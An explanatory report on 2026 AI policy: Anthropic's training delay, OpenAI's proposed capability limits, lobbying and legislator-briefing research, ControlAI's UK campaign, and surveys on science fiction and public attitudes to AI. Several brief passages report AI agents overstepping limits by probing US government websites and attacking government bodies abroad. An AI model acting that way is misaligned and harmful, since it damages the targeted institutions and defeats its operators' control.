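On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that it would last longer if necessary. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from capabilities work to projects such as alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

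As a trial, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes this as a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better versions of themselves without human guidance. Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The same law would require independent testing and let the government block dangerous models before release or even during training.

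Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own proposal the same day. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they want AI companies to agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

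They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. If a model gives each word that comes next a probability of one in 20, its perplexity is 20. If it improves to one in ten, its perplexity is ten. (More exactly, perplexity is *e* raised to the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct next piece of text.) Companies can calculate perplexity with little computing power, and it tracks general ability fairly well. But developers can later train a model to be much better at, for example, hacking without making it any better at predicting text, so a limit on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous change.

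The bigger gap is in enforcement. Altman and Brockman didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Their proposal commits OpenAI to very little so far, while Anthropic has actually carried out its delay.

Amodei calls Anthropic's six-week delay very substantial, because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, it would be giving up half its lead. But Lifland (2026), a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, since Anthropic's other research continues. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. Keeping up the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

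Amodei and Lifland could both be right, because Amodei is measuring how much the delay hurts Anthropic and Lifland is measuring how much it helps everyone else. A delay can hurt a company badly and still make the world hardly any safer. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, had compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's first essay to a proposal to slow down to 50 km/h. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

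### Belief, marketing or a bid for favourable rules

When chief executives warn that their own companies' AI could be dangerous, people wonder about their motives. Some think the warnings are advertising, because they imply that the software is powerful enough to be useful to businesses. Others suspect that big companies want rules that only they can afford to follow. A third possibility is that the executives believe their own warnings.

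In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that corporate concern about AI risk is sincere, noting that many experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power at 10% or more. Some employees have also risked money by leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

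These facts show that the fear is respectable, but an executive could still repeat it for commercial reasons. The dates Alexander cites are better evidence. Amodei and Altman both voiced the fear before they had an AI product to advertise, so they can't have invented it to sell one. In 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed and before he had taken any job in technology, Amodei was discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity. In early 2015, months before co-founding OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence.

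AI executives could be using warnings about risk to promote their companies. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from September, notes that the warnings grew louder just as the companies needed capital before going public. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its listing on 19 November, and its shares rose by 15.9% on the day Amodei announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). The report gives no reason for the rise, and one day's trading can't show that Amodei expected it.

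Marketing is also a poor explanation for some of the companies' behaviour. A company that only wanted to seem powerful could publish warnings and carry on training. OpenAI says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost", although it is the only source for that claim. It also had other reasons to look careful, because its agents had just been caught probing government websites.

The charge that companies want to shape regulation is stronger. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026), who studies the manifestos of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues that all the proposals in the September essay benefit Anthropic. Karpf notes that Amodei wants the government to make every company adopt tests that Anthropic already carries out. Such a rule would cost Anthropic little extra but might cost its competitors a lot. Amodei also wrote that coordinated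 pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would be very attractive to a company in the lead.

Karpf also doubts that the proposed checks would work. Amodei wants outside evaluators to have desks at AI companies and roughly the same access as employees. Karpf argues that if the evaluators earn a fifth of what the employees around them do, they will eventually apply for jobs there, and if the industry pays them well, they won't be independent. He compares this to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at its client Enron.

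Amodei's November essay answers part of this. Karpf had objected that monitoring doesn't work without government force, and Amodei calls for laws that require evaluators and tests. He also makes demands that a company seeking weak rules would be unlikely to make. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes him saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that obeying a federal law shouldn't protect AI companies from being sued. But Amodei's essay doesn't explain how evaluators would stay independent of the people they sit beside.

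Other critics see the warnings as a distraction from present harms or as a trick to hold America back. David Sacks, an investor who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, blames calls for a slowdown on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Both Karpf and Sacks can distrust the same essay, Karpf because he fears that the companies will get the rules they want and Sacks because he fears that there will be any rules at all.

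Sincerity and self-interest can coexist. The economist Bruce Yandle illustrated this with American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers supported them because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The head of an AI company can easily have both kinds of motive. There is strong evidence that Altman and Amodei believe in the danger and that they would profit from some of the remedies they propose, so a legislator is better off examining the proposed rule than trying to determine its author's motives.

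### Whether knowledge led to restraint

Leaders of AI companies have known about the danger for years, but knowing has not been enough to make them hold back. In 2017, Amodei said on a podcast that AI companies might end up in an arms race in which they neglected safety. That year he hired an adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested that OpenAI build a coalition of AI companies to prevent one. Hedley told The New Yorker, in an article that Alexander quotes, that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI would raise more money and win. Nine years later, Brockman signed a call for shared limits. By then Amodei had left OpenAI and co-founded a company that now competes with it.

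Amodei would say that his knowledge of the risk was a reason to build AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so careful people should build it and shame or tempt the others into copying their safeguards. He calls this a race to the top, and admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz thinks that even the best current safeguards are badly inadequate and don't justify that acceleration. Their disagreement is about how well the safeguards work and what competitors would do if careful people didn't build AI, not about whether Amodei understands the danger.

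Amodei also defends not pausing in 2023, arguing that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much. Studying them to understand dangerous AI would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. The argument is reasonable, but it also suited his interests as someone building a company, and outsiders can't tell how much those interests influenced him.

The timing of the pauses suggests that incidents prompted them more than knowledge of the risk did. OpenAI's chief executive had warned of catastrophe for more than a decade, but both of the company's 2026 pauses came after its own agents had misbehaved. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, reported that the second pause came hours after the company disclosed the incidents involving government websites. Anthropic's delay is a partial exception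 because no incident at Anthropic triggered it, though Amodei had already cited the Hugging Face attack as a reason to slow down.

Competition probably explains much of the long wait. The 1,386 employees, who know as much about these systems as anyone, say that each company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The restraint is still small compared with the acceleration. A few weeks before the delay, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

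Knowing about AI risk can still affect what executives do. A chief executive who had never heard of misalignment would be unlikely to delay a model to reduce it, though no leading AI company has such a chief executive to compare with. Knowing the arguments doesn't always make people worry. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio and runs a $3 billion AI company, has heard all the arguments and isn't worried.

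Amodei's actions in January will be a better test than any of the essays. If Anthropic's security and alignment still fall short of its own standard then and a competitor is about to overtake it, he will have to decide whether to keep waiting.

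## Whether information and advice change what legislators do

If ignorance keeps legislators from governing AI well, informing them should change what they do. Researchers have tested this on American state legislators, though mostly with topics other than AI. In Britain, ControlAI has briefed well over 100 parliamentarians and counted how many took a public position. Legislators in both countries responded to information, mostly in ways that required little of them.

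### Stories and fact sheets

In late 2021, Schiff and Schiff, two researchers at Purdue University, worked with a non-partisan think tank to email all of the roughly 7,300 US state legislators. They sent each legislator one of six versions of the email at random and invited them to a webinar about AI. Some versions told a story, others gave neutral expert information with a fact sheet, and a control version had only basic background about the think tank and a link to its website. They then measured whether legislators clicked on the story or fact sheet, clicked to register for the webinar, or attended it.

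Engagement was about 30% higher among legislators who received a story than among those who received the control email. This is a relative increase, so if 10% of the control group had engaged, 13% of the story group would have. Expert information raised engagement as much as stories did. Schiff and Schiff were surprised that it had no advantage, because governments that want to handle AI better usually look for more expertise. Among legislators of both parties, emails about social and ethical harm also drew as much engagement as emails about the economy and geopolitics.

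The stories were true. One was about growing competition between the United States and China, and another was about Robert Williams, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after facial recognition software picked out his photograph. A legislator who reads about Williams learns about a real way AI can go wrong, so the experiment is not evidence that a film about killer robots would be equally useful.

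A click shows that an email caught someone's attention, possibly an aide's in many offices, but it also doesn't show that anyone understood AI better afterwards. Schiff and Schiff didn't test what the legislators learned or follow how they voted. Part of the 30% may reflect how little the control email offered on AI. The experiment also took place a year before ChatGPT came out, when an email about AI was still fairly novel. In 2026, legislators in 48 states have introduced 1,346 bills on AI, according to Transformer.

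Legislatures with full-time members and large staffs engaged much more than those that meet for about a month a year. Schiff and Schiff see this as a dilemma, because the legislatures with the least access to information probably need it most. More encouragingly, legislators were significantly more likely to respond if their state had not yet passed any law on AI.

Stories may also catch legislators' attention on other subjects. Penn State's *Emails with personal stories may be more likely to catch lawmakers’ attention* describes five randomised trials of emails about drug addiction and recovery. The researchers wrote only to legislators who had already championed the issue, so the trials provide little evidence about how to reach uninterested legislators.

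### The same briefing from two people

For *The Limits of Lobbying*, Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2023) briefed randomly chosen legislators about veterans' affairs and higher education, then followed what they did about real bills. Nobody seems to have done the same for AI.

In their first experiment, Camp and colleagues worked with 81 members of a southern state's lower house, which was considering 16 bills to help veterans. Every bill had a drawback. One would have cut income tax for disabled veterans at the state's expense, and business groups opposed another that encouraged paid leave on Veterans Day. The researchers randomly chose which legislators would get a briefing, which four bills it would cover, and who would give it. The briefer was either a disabled veteran who campaigned on these issues and already knew many of the legislators, or a non-partisan member of the legislature's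 staff. Both gave the same information face to face.

The researchers then counted how often legislators cosponsored the bills, or publicly added their names as supporters. The campaigner's briefings made no detectable difference. Legislators who met the staffer were over 10 percentage points more likely to cosponsor a bill than those who got no briefing. But the staffer had by chance been assigned more popular bills, and the gap shrank to about 4 points when the researchers adjusted for this.

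The other three experiments took place in a northern state, where a college's lobbyist and the president of a trade association emailed legislators, asking them to post on Twitter in support of funding for students and campuses. The expert information they supplied had no detectable effect, and in the last experiment no legislator posted.

Camp and colleagues conclude that information can change legislators' positions, but that legislators are cautious about information from lobbyists. The evidence is decent but limited. The campaigner was due to meet only 24 legislators, so the experiment could easily have missed a small effect, and cosponsoring a bill commits a legislator to much less than voting on a closely contested one. The researchers also describe another team's experiment, in which lobbyists won over legislators' aides only when they took the aides out to dinner.

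Other research partly supports the more hopeful half of the conclusion. In *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites*, legislators held inaccurate and biased beliefs about how proposed policies would affect public finances. After they received expert research, their beliefs became more accurate and their positions matched those beliefs more closely. In *Legislating while Learning*, Zelizer (2018) ran field experiments on staff briefings and on the cues legislators take from each other. According to the Niskanen Center's *Policymakers follow informed expertise*, colleagues who shared an office with a briefed legislator also changed their behaviour.

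If this also holds for AI, a legislature could benefit a lot from briefing a few members well, as long as the briefer has no stake in its decisions.

### ControlAI's briefings

Much like the campaigning veteran, ControlAI knows its subject and wants something. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, 126 to parliamentarians in person and 14 to their staff alone. About 42% of the sample were MPs, 35% were members of the House of Lords, and the rest sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

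When ControlAI first showed its statement on extinction risk to MPs and aides, some MPs and aides told it that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". By February 2026, the statement had more than 100 supporters.

The wording is easier to accept than it sounds, though. The first sentence says only that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called for extinction risk to be a global priority, which is true whether or not they are right. The statement then praises the benefits of specialised AI and says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security. It ends with a call for the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its 2024 manifesto, so a Labour MP could sign without departing from party policy.

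Supporters also want different things. Luciana Berger, the Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of the threat and guardrails, but also serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities (*Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, 2026). Someone can consistently want both, but the list of signatories doesn't show what they think the government should do first.

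lgonza and a co-writer posted the most detailed assessment of the campaign on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do good as effectively as possible. The assessment is not independent, because both writers belong to Torchbearer Community, which some of ControlAI's staff helped found, and ControlAI commented on the draft. The writers disclose this and publish their figures, so readers can at least check the reasoning.

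By their count, the statement had 125 signatories by 5 May 2026, after sixteen months of outreach by about three staff. About 48.5% of the politicians who were not already supporters when they met ControlAI went on to sign. ControlAI had held a little over 160 meetings by then. Even if all of them were first meetings with people who hadn't signed, that rate would yield only about 78 signatures, so more than 40 people probably signed without a briefing or before it. Members of the public sent over 10,000 emails through ControlAI's website, but lgonza thinks these emails produced only five to ten signatures.

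The 78 signatures are hard to interpret because politicians chose whether to accept a meeting. The assessment's figures imply that Britain has about 1,400 parliamentarians, including members of the devolved legislatures. Suppose 6% of them, or 84 people, were already worried about AI and were the keenest to accept an invitation. They could have supplied all 78 signatures even if the briefings changed no one's mind. That is surely too pessimistic, given how many parliamentarians were surprised by basic facts about how AI works, but it is consistent with the figures.

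About one in three of the members briefed early on signed, and the share later rose to nearly one in two. Better briefings might explain the rise, but it might equally be that members found it easier to sign once others had. García Martínez says the first ten supporters were the hardest to win, numbers then grew steadily, and signing up became noticeably easier after 40 or 50. García Martínez also credits events outside Parliament, including the spread of sexualised deepfakes, which led some members to ask whether existing law was good enough.

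lgonza concludes that ControlAI is among the fastest and most efficient parliamentary campaigns in recent British history, on the basis of a comparison with eight others. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won 246 parliamentarians in five and a half years, or about 45 a year. ControlAI's rate is about 94 a year. But the ranking depends on whom one counts. Only about 46 of ControlAI's signatories were MPs, which is about 35 a year, while the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. (It also had a wealthy chairman, sympathetic newspapers and a public that already agreed with it.)

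How quickly a campaign recruits legislators is a poor measure of its success. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion, which is one of the easiest things an MP can do. Within 18 months of the campaign's launch, the government had announced a climate bill, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008. ControlAI's campaign has not yet had a comparable result.

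One parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask what to do about the problem, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez now brings up possible next steps much earlier in the conversation.

### From a briefing to a bill

Some parliamentarians have gone further than signing. In January 2026, Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, opened a Lords debate on keeping advanced AI under control and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech, as Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records. Fairfax could have relied on the House of Lords Library's neutral briefing for the debate, which included a part on loss of control, but the Library doesn't help write speeches. Campaigners often have the most effect by doing work for legislators who already agree with them and have too few staff to do it themselves.

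On 8 September, the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* in the Commons. It would prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating artificial superintelligence in the United Kingdom, and offenders could face large fines or prison. The government could monitor and restrict the work that leads up to superintelligence, and would have to seek a global ban. Pinsent Masons quotes the bill's definition, which covers systems that could seriously damage national security because they can displace, circumvent or subvert the human authorities in charge. The definition does not mention consciousness or robot bodies, which suggests that its drafters did not get their understanding of AI from films like *The Terminator*. The ban would be hard to enforce because there is no agreed test for whether a system can displace, circumvent or subvert those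 authorities.

Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill, according to Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also asked him to use Britain's presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek an international agreement in 2027. The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was set for 13 November. A backbencher's bill has little chance of passing without the government's support.

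At the Labour conference that autumn, the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, said there was no point in doing "a bill for the sake of doing a bill" because Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence. Narayan said the country lacked the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, quotes a lawyer, John Buyers, who thinks Narayan overstated the law. A developer who trains a model on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners but is unlikely to be committing a crime.

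A minister with every opportunity to get good advice gave a shaky legal claim as a reason not to act. It is hard to know whether better information would have changed the decision. Narayan may have believed the claim, or may have had other reasons for opposing the bill and given this one because it was convenient. The point about data centres is better, but it counts against only part of the bill. If nobody can build superintelligence in Britain, a British ban on building it would change little, and the bill's duty to seek a global ban would matter most.

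Burnham did tell the same conference that he would put AI at the centre of the G20 presidency and develop a new global code. ControlAI's supporters had asked for an agreement through the G20, so they may have had some influence. But a code meant partly to capture AI's benefits is much weaker than a ban, and other earlier events could have prompted Burnham's announcement even if he had never heard of ControlAI. Breese mentions an Anthropic researcher who resigned in protest and reports of AI agents attacking government bodies in Australia, Canada and the United States.

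AI companies also spend far more time with ministers than ControlAI does. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, British ministers held at least 530 recorded meetings about AI with the industry and its allies, by lgonza's count, and about one with ControlAI. At the department responsible for AI, industry representatives outnumbered all others by nearly nine to one. The comparison with ControlAI isn't a fair one, because ministers have good reasons to meet the companies they may regulate and ControlAI mostly approached backbenchers. Still, the difference in access may explain why 125 supporters in the legislatures might have little effect on the government.

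Lobbyists can be worth their pay without changing anyone's mind. Camp and colleagues tested only whether a lobbyist's expertise led legislators to support a bill publicly. But a company that wants to avoid regulation usually needs to keep a bill from coming to a vote, and it can pursue that through donations or private conversations that no researcher will see.

### Shared worries, different votes

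Legislators who agree about the dangers of AI may still disagree about laws. In December 2021, soon after the email experiment, the same researchers surveyed state legislators. *How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, combines the answers with a close study of early state laws on AI. The survey received 129 replies from 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. Only about 43 replies were from Democrats, so a gap between the parties of less than about 18 percentage points could be chance. The legislators who answered were presumably more interested in AI than most.

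Most respondents in both parties (76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans) thought that AI's social and ethical risks were a major concern and that innovators should take them more seriously. Overall, 65% said it was better to start regulating immediately than to wait. The parties differed much more on how to regulate AI, with 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Most Republicans preferred looser oversight or self-regulation by industry. The survey of local officials showed a similar pattern.

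They also split over some uses of AI. In policing, 51% of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought that AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and the gap was about as wide for autonomous weapons. The two parties hardly differed on self-driving vehicles and personalised recommendations.

The state laws show how agreement broke down in practice.

| Law | What it requires | How legislators voted |
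|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019 | Public access to the workings of software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial | Unanimously in favour |
| Illinois, 2019 | Employers must tell applicants, and get their consent, before AI reviews a video interview | Both parties in favour |
| Illinois, 2021 | Employers that rely solely on AI to choose interviewees must report applicants' race and ethnicity | Some Republicans against |
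| Colorado, 2021 | Insurers must test their own systems for discrimination and report on them | Along party lines |
| Colorado, 2022 | A pause on new facial recognition for police and public schools | Republicans divided |

Idaho's bill at first required proof that the software was free of bias. Some legislators denied that there was any racial bias, and the bill only narrowly got out of committee. Its Republican sponsor then dropped that requirement and argued only that nobody could tell how much weight the software gave to each factor, so the bill became about making the software more transparent, which every legislator could support. In Colorado, by contrast, the debate about insurance was about racial discrimination from the start, and legislators fell back on their parties' existing views on the subject.

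Information did help in Idaho. A representative of the American Civil Liberties Union told legislators about a lawsuit over the state's use of an algorithm in decisions about Medicaid, public health insurance for people on low incomes. Jacobson and colleagues report that this interested some legislators who had earlier opposed the bill. Like the story of Robert Williams, it was a true account of a system going wrong, and this one came from their own state.

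But much of the push for Idaho's law came from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for companies that insure bail. Those companies lose business if software leads judges to release more people without bail. The coalition's director helped draft and amend the bill and testified for it. A legislator could have voted for a sensible transparency law after hearing accurate testimony from someone whose main interest was protecting bail companies from the new software.

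Expert witnesses may have made Colorado's facial recognition law less partisan. Six academics testified, all in favour, while none had testified on the insurance bill the year before. Republicans in the survey were also as willing as Democrats to listen to academics on specific questions, though they gave much more weight to companies. But the opposition to the two bills also differed. Ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill or sought to weaken it, whereas only two witnesses spoke against the facial recognition bill, one of them from Clearview AI, a young firm with little experience of lobbying. Four case studies can't show which difference mattered.

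Jacobson and colleagues expect agreement to get harder because AI developers now lobby in a more coordinated way and because legislators discover disagreements as vague worries turn into specific rules. The researchers looked only at bills that became law, so they may have missed the fiercest disputes. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) finds that the states that lead on AI legislation are younger, wealthier and lean Democratic. Wealthier states can also afford more legislative staff, so this doesn't settle whether politics or expertise makes the difference.

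### Experts on the payroll

In Camp and colleagues' experiment, the legislative staffer did better than the campaigner, which is a fair argument for giving legislatures their own experts. The best-known attempt to do so was the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which Congress created in 1972. Technology assessment is independent expert analysis of a technology, produced for a legislature. Committee chairs requested studies, and a board of a dozen legislators, balanced between the parties, approved them. The OTA produced about 750 reports over 23 years, according to Transformer. Their subjects ranged from acid rain to the accuracy of lie detectors (Moran, 2026, *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*).

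Congress closed the office in 1995, during a Republican drive for smaller government led by Newt Gingrich, then Speaker of the House. The office cost $22 million a year, or about $45 million in today's money, which is slightly less than Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI together spent on lobbying in 2025. Zach Graves of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, thinks a similar office would now cost closer to $100 million.

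The rest of Congress's expert staff has shrunk too. Noveck (2025) told a House committee that committee staffs are about 40% smaller than in 1980. The three agencies that supply Congress with research, audits and budget analysis have lost 45% of their expertise since the mid-1970s. Moran reports that the six largest technology companies employ one lobbyist for every 1.5 members of Congress, or about 360 in total.

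The nearest replacement for the OTA is a science and technology team at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. The team has grown from 49 staff in 2019 to more than 100, but it has to cover all of science and technology, not only AI. Kevin Kosar told Transformer that the team was "better than nothing".

Fellowships fill some of the remaining gap. TechCongress places technologists in members' offices, and the Horizon Fellowship places specialists in Congress and federal agencies. The Foundation for American Innovation trains conservative staff and takes more senior policymakers to San Francisco to hear from AI companies. Samuel Hammond, who runs its AI policy work, says aides often arrive with no instruction except that their boss wants to do something on AI.

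Critics object that many fellowships have links to the technology industry. The experiment with the veteran and the staffer strengthens this objection. If legislators trust a briefing because it comes from a colleague, they will also trust one from a fellow who works in their office, no matter who pays the fellow's salary. Kosar still thinks the fellowships are good on balance.

Congress may be reluctant to hire its own experts because voters dislike a bigger staff and because expertise has become a partisan question. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey, Republicans were about 31 percentage points less likely than Democrats to support building up the government's capacity and expertise in AI. Some legislators may see a new expert office as the first step towards more regulation and vote against funding it, even though they would benefit from advice they trusted. An office that only one party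 wants could also be closed when power changes hands, as the OTA was in 1995.

Rutgers' *Role of State Legislators with STEM Backgrounds in Advancing Evidence-Informed AI Legislation* (2024) describes a plan to send policy briefs on AI to state legislators with scientific training, whom colleagues often already trust on technical matters, and then track the bills these legislators sponsor. This would cost less than setting up a new office, but it depends on voters having elected some scientists.

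Germany kept its parliamentary technology assessment office, and was one of the first countries to publish a parliamentary study of generative AI (systems that produce text or images), six months after ChatGPT came out. This is good evidence that such an office can work quickly. It is harder to tell whether the study improved any law, because Germany's main rules on AI come from the European Union.

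Britain's AI Security Institute has far more technical ability than a typical parliamentary office. The government exempted it from the usual limits on civil service pay so that it could compete for researchers. But it works for ministers. According to Westminster Brief's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), it helps the government identify and assess emerging risks. A backbencher who wants to know whether Narayan is right about superintelligence can read the institute's publications but can't commission a study from it, whereas a committee chair in Congress could commission one from the OTA.

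There is little evidence that such bodies change laws. The best American example may be the OTA's 1983 report on lie detectors, which found very little scientific evidence for using them to screen employees. The report gave opponents of the tests a neutral authority to quote, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from screening employees this way. But the ban came five years after the report, and trade unions and civil liberties groups had wanted one all along.

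The governments with the most AI expertise have not always been the first to legislate on it. Britain has one of the world's strongest teams for testing AI models but no law on frontier AI, while California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws without a comparable team. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, asked a temporary panel of academics and other experts for a report, and in 2025 signed a transparency law that drew on the panel's recommendations. By then both the governor and the legislature wanted a law of some kind, and the experts helped them decide what to put in it.

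## What science fiction does to public beliefs about AI

People who say that science fiction shapes public beliefs about AI may mean that many people know AI mainly through films and novels, that people who watch a lot of science fiction think differently about AI, or that science fiction causes this difference. There is good evidence that the films are widely known, mixed evidence that fans hold different views, and very little evidence on whether science fiction is the cause.

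If a survey finds that science fiction fans are more afraid of AI than other people, the films may have frightened them. People who already worry about machines may also enjoy films about them, or some other trait may lead people both to watch science fiction and to worry. To separate these explanations, researchers have to choose at random who sees a film and then compare the groups.

### How people come across AI

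Most Americans have seen at least one famous film about AI. In a 2016 CBS News poll, only 19% had seen none of several such films, including *The Terminator* and *I, Robot*. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites that poll and reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. Asked where they learned about AI, 40% named films or television shows, slightly fewer than named social media (45%) or television reports (42%), but about three times as many as named their own use of AI products (13%). The 13% figure predates ChatGPT and is surely much higher now.

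People rarely mention fiction when asked about AI. Cave and colleagues surveyed 1,078 people in Britain and asked those who had heard of AI how they would describe it to a friend. Of the 622 who answered, a quarter mentioned robots, but only 14 (about 2%) mentioned fiction, and two of those named *The Terminator*. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) reports a March 2020 survey that asked 1,936 American adults for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About 11% mentioned science fiction, and fewer than 2% mentioned the Terminator or Skynet. The American survey asked for an association and the British one for a description, which may explain much of the difference in how often people mentioned fiction.

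Mentions of robots are harder to interpret. More than a quarter of the American respondents mentioned them too, and Cave and colleagues think this is partly because films so often give AI a body. But someone who says "robots" might be picturing the Terminator or the machines in a car factory, and neither survey included a question to distinguish the two.

Cave and colleagues also showed respondents eight statements about what AI might do, based on the four hopes and four fears common in stories about intelligent machines. The table gives the percentage who had heard each idea "in the media or in conversation", who were clearly concerned or excited about it, and who thought it likely to come true.

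| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% |
| Make people over-reliant and replace them in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% |
| Enable computers to become more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% |
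| Cater to us so well that we prefer it to people | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% |
| Revolutionise medicine so that we could live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% |
| Enhance our bodies until we are more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% |

The survey shows that the ideas in these stories are widely known, but not that people got them from stories, since "the media" includes the news. The statement about powerful computers was meant to represent the fear of an uprising, but it doesn't mention one. Someone who had read a serious article about superintelligence could have recognised the statement and thought it likely without having any film in mind.

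People also worried about ideas that few of them had heard before. Only 20% had heard that we might come to prefer AI to human company, but 51% were concerned about it, the same share as for the much better-known idea that AI will replace people. This suggests that an idea may frighten people even if it is unfamiliar, but the evidence is weak because the two statements overlapped (the researchers admit this was an oversight) and the published results don't compare the worries of people who had and hadn't heard each idea.

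### Do fans think differently?

American researchers have compared keen viewers of science fiction with other people in several surveys. The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked about autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, and described the results in Good Authority, a political science site for the public. Liang and Lee, whose work Pintér summarises, measured fear of robots and AI. Brewer and colleagues asked whether people supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it, and questioned 1,205 of them again six months later.

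In February 2024, another team surveyed 1,015 American adults about two technologies that don't exist yet: mind uploading, which would copy a human mind into a computer, and terraforming, which would make other planets habitable. For these two technologies, the table compares people who watch science fiction nearly every day with people who watch it less than a few times a month, adjusting for age, education and other differences.

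| Survey | Attitude | Among people who watch more science fiction |
|---|---|---|
| Young and Carpenter, 2013 | Opposition to autonomous weapons | Higher among the keenest viewers |
| Liang and Lee, 2015 | Fear of autonomous robots and AI | Moderately higher |
| Brewer and colleagues, March 2020 | Support for AI | No significant difference |
| Brewer and colleagues, March to September 2020 | Change in support for AI | No significant difference |
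| 2024 survey | Support for mind uploading | About 0.9 points higher on a five-point scale |
| 2024 survey | Support for terraforming | About 0.5 points higher on a five-point scale |
| 2024 survey | Belief that mind uploading is likely | No significant difference |
| 2024 survey | Belief that terraforming is likely | About 0.2 points higher on a four-point scale |

Science fiction fans were more opposed to armed robots but keener on copying minds into computers, even though one episode of the television series *Black Mirror* features a man who imprisons uploaded minds as servants. These results don't support a simple claim that fans are hostile to technology. The results for AI also conflict less than they seem to, because someone can fear AI and still want the government to fund research on it, perhaps to make it safer.

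Which films people watch may also matter. Pintér reports that Young and Carpenter found more opposition to autonomous weapons among viewers of frightening series such as *The Terminator* than among viewers of hopeful ones such as *Star Trek*. This fits the idea that people absorb a film's message, but a dislike of military technology might also affect which series people choose to watch.

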